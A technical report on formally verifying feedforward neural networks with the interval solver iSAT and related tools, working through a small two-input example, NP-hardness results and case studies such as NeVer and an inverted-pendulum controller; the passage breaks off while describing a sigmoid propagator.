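# iSAT and other solvers for verifying neural networks

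## What a neural network verifier has to decide

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. It tries to prove that the output meets the requirement for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it does not. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the first attempts, mostly for avionics, to the early 2000s. Interest revived after papers in 2014 and 2015 on adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an input that make a good network give a wrong answer.

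iSAT, a general satisfiability solver that reasons with intervals and handles functions such as the exponential directly, can do this job. So can tools that specialise in neural networks, such as Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. All of them answer the same kind of question.

### The network

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron takes the values v1, …, vn from the previous layer, computes a weighted sum z = b + w1·v1 + … + wn·vn, and outputs a(z), where a is an activation function. Training sets the weights w and the bias b, which are constants for the verifier. The last layer usually outputs its weighted sums without an activation function. The whole network is a function F from an input vector to an output vector. A classifier has one output per label, and its answer is the label with the largest output.

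Three activation functions matter most here:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), which rises from −1 to 1

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so once you fix which piece applies at every neuron, the whole network is a linear function on the inputs that fit that choice. Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, and a solver that treats them exactly has to handle the exponential function.

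A very small network will serve as the example throughout. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and

h1 = a(x1 + x2), h2 = a(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2,

where a is either ReLU or the sigmoid.

### The query

Write P for the condition on the inputs and Q for the requirement on the outputs. The property to prove is that P(x) implies Q(F(x)) for every x. A solver works on the negation. It looks for values x and y such that

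P(x) holds, y = F(x), and Q(y) fails.

If such values exist, the query is satisfiable and x is a counterexample. If none exist, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, stress that the solver has to show that no counterexample can exist, not just fail to find one. In most of the literature, P is a box, with one interval per input, and Q is a set of linear inequalities on the outputs.

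Researchers most often check local robustness. Given an image a that the network correctly labels c, and a small number ε, P requires every pixel of x to lie within ε of the same pixel of a. Q requires the output for label c to be at least as large as the output for every other label. A counterexample is an image almost identical to a for which some other label scores higher than c. A proof covers only one image and one value of ε, so each new image needs its own proof.

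The other typical property is a safety rule for a controller. The box describes a situation, and Q excludes the wrong action. For example, a braking system might have to output at least 0.8 whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 10 metres and the closing speed is over 5 metres per second. The standard benchmark of this kind is ACAS Xu, a family of networks for collision avoidance between aircraft. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) is one of many papers that evaluate a solver on it. Such rules concern a single decision. A rule about behaviour over time, such as one requiring a variable that crosses a threshold to soon fall back below it, also needs a model of the controller's surroundings. Tools such as *Verisig* (2018) analyse the controller and this model together.

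A verifier can only check properties that someone has stated formally. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can state formally when a picture shows a dog, and that if we could, we probably would not need the network. People can, however, formally state properties such as robustness, fairness (changing a sensitive feature does not change a loan decision) or the equivalence of a large network and a smaller replacement.

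### Sound, complete, and why tests do not suffice

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete for a class of queries if it can settle every query in that class, given enough time. Some authors, including Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, also count a wrong "satisfiable" as a breach of soundness. That mistake is less serious in practice because anyone can check the alleged counterexample by running the network on it.

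Soundness and completeness are each of little use without the other. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but never decides anything. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between completeness and speed. A complete verifier can take exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one computes an approximation in polynomial time but sometimes leaves the query undecided.

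*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) notes that testing can handle state-of-the-art networks that verification cannot, but gives no provable guarantee. One of Bollig's examples, a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons, shows why the missing guarantee matters. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. A tester would conclude that it computes approximately the larger of its two inputs. But on (−5, −5) it returns 0.07 rather than a value near −5.

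Picking test inputs at random across the whole region helps, but not enough. In the small network with ReLU, y can exceed 1.999 when x1 is very close to 1, but only about one random input in 4,000 shows this, so a run of 1,000 random tests misses it about 78% of the time. That network has only two inputs, so its region is tiny compared with that of an image, which has thousands. A single failing test settles a query because it is a counterexample, but no number of passing tests can prove that no counterexample exists, because the box always contains untried inputs.

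### Forward intervals and the dependency problem

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic. Each quantity gets a lower and an upper bound, and the solver carries the bounds forward through the network with a few rules:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- for an activation that never decreases, apply it to both ends

On the small network with ReLU, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie in [−2, 2]. So h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2], and y lies in [0, 4].

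The true maximum of y is 2. h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1, so no input does both. But interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so when it adds the two, it ignores the fact that both depend on the same x1 and x2. This is called the dependency problem. The simplest example is x − x, which is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2]. Kern and colleagues give a similar two-neuron sum with ½ subtracted at the end, where intervals alone give an upper bound of 3.5. If the bounds are kept as formulas in x1 and x2 until the last step, the x2 terms cancel and the bound drops to 2.5. The error compounds in deeper networks because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the previous one.

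The sigmoid version behaves the same way, with smaller numbers. Forward intervals give an upper bound of about 1.76 for y, but the true maximum is about 1.46, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

This report will return to two queries on the ReLU version, whether y can exceed 2.5 and whether it can exceed 2. Both are unsatisfiable, but the interval bound of 4 is too loose to prove either. Suppose the solver cuts the range of x2 into pieces of width w and bounds y on each piece separately. The bound on every piece is 2 + w, so four pieces of width 0.5 prove that y never exceeds 2.5. No finite number of pieces can prove that y never exceeds 2, because 2 + w is always greater than 2. That threshold is the exact maximum of y, which the network attains along the whole edge x1 = 1. Two ways to improve on forward intervals are to reason backward from the output to the inputs, as iSAT does, and to replace each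 activation by straight-line bounds (linear relaxation).

### How hard the question is

For ReLU there is also an exact method, which is to try every combination of pieces. The small network has four:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2·x1 | 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | at most 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x1 − x2 | at most 2 |
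| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

That settles both queries. Each row is a linear problem, which standard linear programming solves quickly. But n neurons give up to 2^n rows, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

Clever solvers skip most combinations, but nobody expects a method that is fast on every query, because the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange prove this in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) by translating 3SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, into a neural network. Each variable becomes an input, each clause becomes a few neurons that output 1 exactly when the clause holds, and the output layer adds up the clauses. A few more neurons force every input to be exactly 0 or 1, so the sum can equal the number of clauses if and only if the formula has a solution.

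The first published proof, by Guy Katz and colleagues in their paper on the solver Reluplex, got this last step wrong, though nobody doubted the result. It used a group of neurons meant to accept only values near 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that the group also accepts every value in between. They use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ instead, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues also corrected the step in a longer version of their paper.

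Verification seems to be hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange find that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that sparse, small weights do not make the problem easier, and that simple enumeration is "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the number of inputs. The problem is easy when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, because enumerating the linear pieces then takes polynomial time. These are all worst-case results, so heuristics can still do well on the networks people train.

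Formulas over the real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable, meaning that one algorithm can settle all of them. Smooth activations usually involve transcendental functions, and constraints that mix these with arithmetic are undecidable in general. Isac and colleagues cite the standard example, real arithmetic with the exponential, the sine and the constants log 2 and π. A solver that accepts all such formulas cannot be complete.

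A sigmoid network needs the exponential but not the sine. Whether real arithmetic with the exponential alone is decidable has been an open question since the 1950s, known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Isac and colleagues link verification to this problem. In one direction the link is simple, because replacing each sigmoid y = sigmoid(x) with the equation (e^x + 1)·y = e^x turns the query into a formula in that arithmetic. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore decide every verification query on a sigmoid network.

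For the converse they have to rebuild multiplication out of activation functions. They note that for x between 0 and 1

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x,

and once the logarithm is available, multiplication follows from ln(a·b) = ln a + ln b. The term ln(1 + x) comes from a rarer activation, NLReLU, defined as ln(1 + ReLU(x)). So the full equivalence covers networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. For networks with only the sigmoid, a direct algorithm might exist even if Tarski's problem turns out to be undecidable.

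There are two ways around this. *Verisig* proves that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable under mild assumptions on their parameters, and the small network has only one. Otherwise, the solver can accept a tolerance, allowing every constraint to be off by some small positive δ. *Verisig* argues that this makes the problem decidable for any depth, and Isac and colleagues report that finding the range of the output up to a fixed error is NP-complete, so it is no harder than verifying ReLU networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds a similar difference for other activations. Its tolerant version of the problem is NP-complete, while exact verification with, say, arctan is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The drawback of a tolerance is that on queries with no slack, such as "is y above 2 possible?",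 a solver may report a near miss that is not a counterexample.

### From files to an answer

Until about 2020 each verifier had its own input format. Most now read the network from an ONNX file, a common format for storing trained networks, and the query from a VNN-LIB file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe the convention of version 1.0, in which X0, X1 and so on stand for the inputs and Y0, Y1 and so on for the outputs. In that notation the first query on the small network reads:

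```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (> Y0 2.5))
```

The last line describes the bad outputs, so "unsatisfiable" means that no allowed input produces one. The network is deliberately left out so that the solver can check the same file that engineers deploy. A general solver such as iSAT works from constraints instead, so someone must first write every weighted sum and activation as an equation.

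*TorchLean* (2026) points out that the meaning of an ONNX operation depends on the version of the operator set. ONNX has no formal semantics. VNN-LIB 1.0 also lacks one, and developers have implemented incompatible variants of it. Its users cannot specify whether numbers are exact reals or the rounded floating-point numbers on which the deployed network runs, and rounding errors can make a proof wrong. It also allows only one network per query, so users have had to merge two networks into one ONNX file to compare them, and the merged file is not the one in use. Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues have formalised in the proof assistant Agda, adds number types and queries over several networks.

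The solver returns "satisfiable" with a counterexample, "unsatisfiable", or no verdict because it ran out of time or precision. A counterexample takes a fraction of a second to check. An "unsatisfiable" verdict has no such quick check unless the solver also writes out a proof that a second program can check.

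## How iSAT searches with intervals and learned clauses

iSAT's developers built it to check hybrid systems rather than neural networks. Hybrid systems mix continuous quantities, such as a train's speed, with discrete ones, such as whether a brake is on or off. *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* (Fränzle, Herde and colleagues, 2007) introduced the algorithm, which HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3 have implemented in turn. The University of Freiburg's *iSAT* page lists developers from Freiburg and Oldenburg. This HySAT is different from an older solver of the same name, as the developers note on the University of Oldenburg's *HySAT* page.

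iSAT checks whether a hybrid system can reach a bad state by unrolling the system's behaviour. It makes one copy of every variable per time step, links each copy to the next, and looks for values that describe a run from an allowed state to a bad one. *iSAT3 Manual* (Scheibler, 2016) gives an example in which a number x starts at 0.5, the system alternately adds 2 to it and halves it, and the solver checks whether x can exceed 3.5. The formula is unsatisfiable with zero to four steps, but with five the solver finds the run 0.5, 2.5, 1.25, 3.25, 1.625, 3.625. A feedforward network has no time steps, so a query about the network alone needs only one copy of each variable.

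### From a formula to small constraints

For a single query, the user writes a file that declares the variables and then lists the constraints. The query "can y exceed 2.5?" on the small ReLU network takes six lines:

```
DECL
  real [-1, 1] x1, x2;
  real [0, 4] y;
EXPR
  y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 - x2);
  y > 2.5;
```

The input language has a max operator, so ReLU needs no special encoding. It also has an exponential, from which a user can build the sigmoid. Every variable needs a finite range. Scheibler recommends small ranges because they save time, but a range that is too small can produce a wrong answer. If the file declared y in [0, 2], the query would be unsatisfiable regardless of the network.

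iSAT breaks each constraint into pieces that contain one operation each, with an auxiliary variable for every intermediate result. Here the pieces are

s1 = x1 + x2, s2 = x1 − x2, h1 = max(0, s1), h2 = max(0, s2), y = h1 + h2, y > 2.5.

It also turns the logical structure into clauses. A clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold, and a solution must satisfy every clause. For instance, a robustness query contains the clause that label 0 or label 1 or some other wrong label scores higher than the right one.

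After this step the solver needs only one set of rules per operation, however complicated the original formula was. But the step also creates a large number of variables. For example, a neuron that reads a small image of 784 pixels needs 783 additions for its weighted sum. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, noticed that iSAT arranged long sums as lopsided chains, and that the time to prepare them grew exponentially with the number of terms. They changed iSAT to build balanced sums, which also shortened the search, for reasons they left open. Even then, their test sums with more than 4,096 terms exceeded the memory limit of 16 gigabytes.

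### Deduction

The solver keeps one interval for each variable. Together the intervals form a box, which the solver tries to shrink without losing any solution. It uses interval constraint propagation (ICP), which takes the small constraints one at a time and removes values that appear in no solution of that constraint.

Forward interval arithmetic is half of the method. The other half goes backward:

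- If z = u + v, then u lies in the interval of z minus the interval of v, and the same holds with u and v swapped.
- If h = max(0, s), then s cannot exceed the upper bound of h. If h has a positive lower bound, s has the same lower bound.
- If z = f(u) for an increasing function f such as the sigmoid, the inverse of f turns the bounds of z into bounds on u.

A tighter bound on one variable often allows a tighter bound on another, so the solver keeps going through the constraints until no bound changes or an interval becomes empty. An empty interval proves that the box contains no solution.

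Scheibler illustrates this with the constraint x·y = 8, where x and y both lie in [2, 4]. Propagation removes nothing at first, because for every x in [2, 4], y = 8/x is also in [2, 4]. But once x is at least 3, y can be at most 8/3.

A computer cannot store 8/3 exactly. If it rounded the upper bound on y down to 2.666, the box would lose the solution x = 3, y = 8/3. iSAT therefore rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, to the next number the machine can represent. This makes the intervals slightly too wide, but Grundt and colleagues point out that it cannot remove a solution.

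Outward rounding accounts only for the solver's rounding errors, but the network makes rounding errors too. Since version 0.03, iSAT3 has offered separate number types that follow C's floating-point arithmetic. A user could use them to model a ReLU network exactly as the machine computes it, provided the additions come in the same order. Scheibler's list of operators for these types has no exponential, so a user can't directly model a sigmoid network this way.

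### Decisions, conflicts and learned clauses

When propagation stalls, the solver makes a decision by picking a variable, splitting its interval in two and setting one part aside. It then propagates again on the remaining part. If an interval becomes empty, the solver has reached a conflict, so it undoes one or more decisions and moves to a part of the box it has not yet explored. If no such part is left, the formula is unsatisfiable.

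Solvers for Boolean formulas (SAT solvers) use the same loop, except that a decision sets a variable to true or false. Much of their speed comes from clause learning. After a conflict, the solver identifies the decisions that caused it and adds a clause that forbids this combination. iSAT learns clauses in the same way, but its clauses forbid combinations of bounds.

Suppose that the small network had a third input, x3, which feeds some other part of the network. The query is whether y can exceed 2. The solver first decides that x3 ≤ 0 and then that x1 ≤ 0. Then s1 and s2 are at most 1, so h1 and h2 are too, and y is at most 2, which contradicts y > 2. iSAT records which bounds it used to derive each new bound, so it can trace the conflict back to x1 ≤ 0 and the original ranges of the inputs. The decision on x3 played no part. The solver therefore learns the clause x1 > 0, undoes both decisions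 at once, and never searches x1 ≤ 0 again, whatever the value of x3. Without learning, it would repeat the same derivation for x3 > 0.

Most conflicts depend on more than one decision. If the solver decides that x2 ≥ 0 and then that x1 ≤ 0.5, h1 is at most 1.5 and h2 is at most 0.5, so y again cannot exceed 2. The solver learns the clause "x1 > 0.5 or x2 < 0". Whenever it later searches a region where x2 ≥ 0, it immediately deduces that x1 > 0.5.

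Many SMT solvers keep logic and arithmetic apart. A SAT solver proposes a combination of constraints, and a second program checks whether the combination has a solution. In iSAT the SAT part controls the interval propagation directly. The University of Freiburg group argues that this is why the techniques behind fast SAT solving, including learning, restarts and jumps back over several decisions, carry over to nonlinear arithmetic. HySAT and the first iSAT work on the bounds themselves, while iSAT3 represents them by literals, the true-or-false units of an ordinary SAT solver. (NeuralSAT applies clause learning to networks in a different way, with clauses about which piece of each ReLU applies.)

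Herde (2011) reports in the *Conclusion* chapter of his book on the iSAT algorithm that it can handle formulas with tens of thousands of variables. This is a poor guide to how large a network iSAT can handle, because almost every variable in a fully connected network depends on every input, which leaves few independent parts for the solver to treat separately.

### When the search stops

Over the real numbers, this loop might never end. The solver can always halve an interval again, and propagation alone can go on forever. For example, if the constraints are u = v and v = u/2, with both variables in [0, 1], the only solution is u = v = 0. But each propagation pass only halves the intervals, to [0, 0.5], then [0, 0.25], and so on.

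iSAT3 has two settings that force it to stop. It does not split an interval whose width is below the minimal splitting width. It also ignores a new bound that improves on the old one by no more than the minimum progress, unless the new bound leads to a conflict.

Neither setting can produce a false proof, because ignoring a bound or leaving a box unsplit never rules out a possible solution. So iSAT is sound in the previous section's sense. If iSAT3 reports "unsatisfiable", the formula has no solution, assuming, as Scheibler adds, that the program has no bugs.

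"Satisfiable" is also a definite answer. It means that every choice of values from the reported intervals solves the formula. When Scheibler asks for whole numbers from 1 to 100 with a² + b² = c², the solver returns 3, 4 and 5, each as an interval containing only that number.

The remaining outcome is a candidate solution, a small box that the solver could not rule out but also could not confirm contains a solution. Scheibler says that there is usually a solution inside the box or nearby, and recommends a second run with smaller settings if the user doubts it.

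Candidate solutions are common with neural networks because every neuron contributes an equation. Any box with nonzero width contains points that violate the equation, so the solver can rarely confirm the whole box. But the user can easily check a point in the box by running the network on it. If the query is whether y can exceed 1.9 and the candidate box contains x1 = 0.98 and x2 = 0.3, the user can run the network on these inputs and get y = 1.96, which is a real counterexample. If the output is acceptable, the query remains open, since another point in the box might give a y above 1.9. dReal, another interval solver, gives a precise guarantee for answers of this kind.

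### The small network, solved backward

The solver had to cut x2 into four pieces to prove that y never exceeds 2.5 using forward intervals alone, but with backward propagation it can prove this without any cuts.

iSAT starts from y > 2.5. Since h1 and h2 are each at most 2, both must be above 0.5. Because both are positive, s1 and s2 equal h1 and h2 and are above 0.5 as well. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 = s1 − x1 is above −0.5 and x2 = x1 − s2 is below 0.5, which completes round one.

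In round two, the solver computes bounds forward again with the smaller range of x2. The sums s1 and s2 are now below 1.5, and so are h1 and h2. For y to exceed 2.5, h1 and h2 must each be above 1. The same two equations for x2 now require it to be both above 0 and below 0, which is impossible.

| | At the start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 0 to 2 | above 0.5, at most 2 | above 1, below 1.5 |
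| x2 | −1 to 1 | above −0.5, below 0.5 | empty |

Propagating the requirement on y back to the inputs reveals a conflict there. Forward interval propagation misses this conflict because it doesn't determine what a large y would require of the inputs.

The number of rounds in the proof depends on the slack g, the gap between the threshold and the true maximum of 2. Each round removes g from both ends of the range of x2. The half-width of that range starts at 1, so the solver needs about 1/g rounds, which is two for a threshold of 2.5, about 100 for 2.01 and about 1,000 for 2.001.

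The settings start to matter when the slack is this small. Suppose the threshold is 2.001, and the minimal splitting width and the minimum progress are both 0.01. The solver ignores the new bounds on x2 because each improves on the old one by only 0.001. Instead, it halves the range of x2 eight times, which gives pieces about 0.008 wide, too narrow to split further. On such a piece the upper bound of y is about 2.008, so the solver cannot rule the piece out and returns a candidate solution. With both settings at 0.0005, it proves the query unsatisfiable.

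For the question "can y exceed 2?", the slack is zero and no setting helps. In the first round, h1 and h2 must be above 0 and x2 must lie strictly between −1 and 1. This removes only the two end points from the range of x2, and later rounds remove nothing.

Splitting narrows the intervals a little further. On the piece where x2 lies in [0, 0.5], propagation narrows x1 to values above 0.5. In general, on a piece of width w, it narrows x1 to between 1 − w and 1. Once boxes are small enough, the solver can discard those that don't touch x1 = 1, but every box that touches this edge survives, however finely the solver splits x2. With a minimal splitting width of 0.01, the solver reports a box with x1 between about 0.992 and 1 and y between 2 and about 2.008 as a candidate solution, although the query is unsatisfiable.

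What makes this failure frustrating is how close the solver comes to a proof. On the piece where x2 lies in [0, 0.5], it has already deduced that h1 is above 1 and h2 above 0.5. Both neurons are therefore on their positive piece, where

y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1,

and 2·x1 cannot exceed 2. Anyone who adds the two equations sees this immediately. But iSAT looks at one small constraint at a time and passes on nothing except the end points of intervals, so the dependency problem remains. Linear programming can combine the equations, which is one reason why most specialised verifiers use linear constraints or linear bounds instead of plain intervals.

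In practice, the threshold rarely equals the maximum exactly. A more common difficulty is that the slack is small compared with the looseness of the intervals, so the solver has to split many inputs. Cutting each of ten inputs into four pieces gives about a million boxes. Learned clauses rule out many of them in groups, but this may not be enough.

Backward propagation also weakens as sums get longer. Suppose z is the sum of 100 terms that each lie in [0, 1], and z must exceed 50. Any 99 of the terms could add up to 99, so the solver cannot narrow the range of the remaining one. It gets a useful lower bound on a term only when z must exceed 99. The small network has two terms per sum, which is the best case for this kind of reasoning. iSAT's advantage is that the same steps also work for the exponential, the sine or a product of two variables, so nobody has to replace these functions by straight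 lines first.

### Who can obtain iSAT

The University of Freiburg offers iSAT3 versions 0.01 to 0.04 without warranty and only for research and evaluation. Commercial use requires written permission. Freiburg also offers iSAT 1.0 for Linux, and the University of Oldenburg's *Downloads* page still has HySAT for Linux and Windows.

Releases have been rare. Version 0.01 dates from December 2013, 0.02 from April 2014 and 0.03 from December 2016. Version 0.04 has no date on the project page, which names Tobias Seufert and Tobias Faller as developers. This makes it hard to tell how actively anyone maintains the program, but researchers have continued to use the iSAT family. Grundt and colleagues extended iSAT in 2022 with a propagation rule for the sigmoid. Moradkhani's 2024 doctoral thesis at Oldenburg, *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, applied it to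 networks with curved activation functions.

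## What HySAT and iSAT have proved about neural networks

The first researchers to verify a neural network with HySAT covered the sigmoid curve with boxes instead of using HySAT's exponential function, so the solver only had to handle linear constraints. In 2022, a group that included Martin Fränzle, one of the inventors of the iSAT algorithm, compared the two options and found that iSAT usually does better with the sigmoid itself.

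### NeVer and the robot arm

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) verifies a network that uses the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis. The network has one hidden layer of three sigmoid neurons. Pulina and Tacchella trained it on 141 examples from a simulator, all with the tip between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range they considered safe. They then asked whether any allowed combination of angles makes the network predict a position outside that range.

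They chose boxes because exact reasoning about such functions is undecidable in general, and because they feared that even an approximate treatment would be too slow for realistic networks. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 over a stretch of width p, and a box p wide and p/4 high covers that stretch. The solver gets a row of these boxes in place of the sigmoid and may pick any output inside the box that the input falls into. This looser network can produce every output of the real one and some others, so if its outputs always stay in the safe range, the real network's outputs do too.

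The drawback of using boxes is that they can cause false alarms. In the small network from the earlier sections, with sigmoid neurons, the true maximum of y is about 1.462, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both weighted sums equal 1. Suppose the solver has to check whether y can exceed 1.5. With p = 0.5, the box at 1 allows each neuron any output from 0.731 to 0.856, so y can apparently reach 1.71. The solver therefore reports a spurious counterexample, which is one that the real network does not produce. With p = 0.05, the largest apparent value falls to about 1.487, so the solver no longer reports it.

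Pulina and Tacchella built this into a loop in a tool called NeVer ("Neural networks Verifier"). HySAT checks the looser network. If it reports "unsatisfiable", the property holds. Otherwise NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint of the box that HySAT returned. If the output violates the property, NeVer has found a real counterexample and stops. If not, it divides p by 1.1 and tries again.

For the range from −0.35 to 0.35, NeVer found a real counterexample in about two seconds. Pulina and Tacchella then widened the range until a proof succeeded. NeVer still found a violation at ±0.55, but it proved there was none at ±0.575, which took 11 passes and about six seconds. So the network's most extreme prediction is between 0.55 and 0.575 metres from the centre, and the narrowest range they could guarantee was about 64% wider than the one they wanted.

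At one of the spurious counterexamples, the network predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17, an error of 31 centimetres. Ordinary testing had not revealed an error this large. When Pulina and Tacchella left out each training example in turn and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 2.4 centimetres and the worst was 12.3.

This suggested a use for spurious counterexamples. Pulina and Tacchella added that input to the training set, with the correct answer from the simulator, and trained a new network. NeVer could then guarantee ±0.4, and after a second such addition ±0.355, almost the range they wanted. For comparison, they also trained ten networks in each round, each with one random example added instead. NeVer's guarantees for these ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6 in the first round and from ±0.4 to ±0.56 in the second.

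Most applications have no simulator to supply the right answer, so the automatic version of this repair uses the old network's output as the label. This version reached ±0.45. Pulina and Tacchella had no theory of why the method works, and they warn that adding an example sometimes made a previously provable range unprovable. Each repair also produces a new network, so the old proof no longer applies and verification has to start again.

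All of this took seconds, but the network had only three hidden neurons and the boxes were coarse. Pulina and Tacchella also measured what finer boxes cost, on a query that is easy enough for the coarsest ones to settle, whether the prediction can leave ±0.65:

| Width of the boxes | Variables in HySAT | Clauses in HySAT | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
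| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

Making the boxes ten times narrower multiplied the number of variables by about ten, but it multiplied the solving time by more than 200 at the first step and by more than 3,000 at the second. NeVer therefore starts with wide boxes and narrows them only when necessary.

In a 2018 survey, Leofante and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, counted this as the first paper on the automated verification of shallow networks. Zakrzewski had studied formal guarantees for a network's accuracy in 2001, but with an analytical method rather than a general algorithm. NeVer's successor takes a different approach. In *pyNeVer*, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella describe a framework that takes its basic techniques from NNV, a tool that computes with sets of values, and combines them with ideas from ERAN, another specialised verifier.

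### General solvers on the same task

Once boxes have replaced the sigmoid, the query is a logical combination of linear constraints, so any SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for linear arithmetic can take the place of HySAT. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) therefore evaluated the leading SMT solvers of the time on networks of this kind. Besides limits on the output, they considered robustness around a given input and the sensitivity of the whole network.

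They presented the task as an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers. Leofante and colleagues say that these early attempts could handle networks with at most tens of activation functions, and that the encoding hardly scales to the deep networks people now use.

The number of combinations explains much of the difficulty. With p = 0.5 the sigmoid needs about ten boxes, so a network with 20 hidden neurons has up to 10^20 ways to assign a box to each neuron. If each failed assignment rules out only a few others, a solver that handles logic and arithmetic separately makes almost no progress. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes the same problem for piecewise linear networks, where the SMT solver has to go through many combinations of linear pieces before it finishes. Researchers responded by building specialised solvers for those networks.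 For the sigmoid, a researcher could also drop the boxes and use a solver that handles the exponential function directly.

### iSAT3 and the inverted pendulum

Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues did this with iSAT3 in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015). Their network controls a cart on a rail with a pole standing loosely on top. Every 20 milliseconds, the network receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and outputs the force to apply to the cart. The pole starts almost upright, and the cart has to reach a certain part of the rail without letting the pole fall. Checking this is harder than checking whether a single output is acceptable, because the solver has to follow the network and the physics together over many time steps.

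iSAT3 supports every operation in the network, so the translation of the network itself was direct. The physics was harder because iSAT3 does not accept differential equations. Scheibler and colleagues used the approximation from the simulator in which the controller had been trained. It divides each 20-millisecond step into ten smaller ones and evaluates the formulas for the two accelerations four times in each. Written out without loops, this gave more than 400 constraints. At that rate, one second of balancing takes 50 steps and about 20,000 constraints.

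iSAT3 performed poorly on these formulas, for two reasons. One was the minimum progress setting, which makes the solver ignore small improvements to a bound. Each ignored improvement leaves an interval slightly too wide, and over hundreds of chained constraints the solver has to make up for this with extra splits. A smaller setting avoids the problem but fills the memory with millions of new bounds.

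The other reason was the order in which the solver processes its constraints. Scheibler and colleagues give a two-line example:

h1 = x + h2, h2 = x²

When the range of x changes, the solver may update h1 first, using the old range of h2. It then updates h2 and has to update h1 again. Starting with h2 would have required only one update of each. The formulas contained hundreds of constraints like these. Sorting them in advance does not solve the problem, because iSAT3 also propagates backward, and the best order for one direction is wrong for the other.

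Scheibler and colleagues responded by moving most of the calculation into two special deduction functions, one for the whole network and one for the physics. iSAT3 then handles only five variables per time step (the four measurements and the force), and the special functions compute the bounds between them in a fixed order. This substantially reduced memory use and running time, but they could still analyse only rather short stretches of time, and they describe the work as a first step.

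Ehlers reports that the problem was already challenging with networks of 26 nodes. Most of the difficulty Scheibler and colleagues describe comes from the physics and from the repetition over time, neither of which is part of a query about a single decision. The later tests at Oldenburg used single-decision queries and include proofs for much larger networks, so 26 nodes is not a general limit on what iSAT can verify, although people sometimes take it as one.

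### Three ways to give iSAT a sigmoid

The tests by Grundt and colleagues are the most detailed study of iSAT on neural networks. They took networks with sigmoid neurons, translated them from ONNX files into iSAT's input language, and compared three ways of writing y = sigmoid(x):

- **Composition.** iSAT has an exponential but no division, so they wrote the sigmoid as y·(1 + exp(−x)) = 1. iSAT splits this into several small constraints with auxiliary variables between them.
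- **Boxes.** As in NeVer, a row of boxes replaces the curve. Between −8 and 8 there are 32 boxes, each 0.5 wide, and one more at each end covers everything beyond. Each box is a logical rule: if x lies in this range, y lies in that one.
- **A dedicated propagator.** They extended iSAT with a new basic operation for the sigmoid, which has its own rules for narrowing intervals.

The dedicated propagator has a forward rule and a backward rule. Write σ for the sigmoid, and suppose that x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. The forward rule narrows y to the part of [c, d] that also lies in [σ(a), σ(b)]. The backward rule narrows x to the part of [a, b] that also lies in [σ⁻¹(c), σ⁻¹(d)], where

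σ⁻¹(y) = −ln(1/y − 1).

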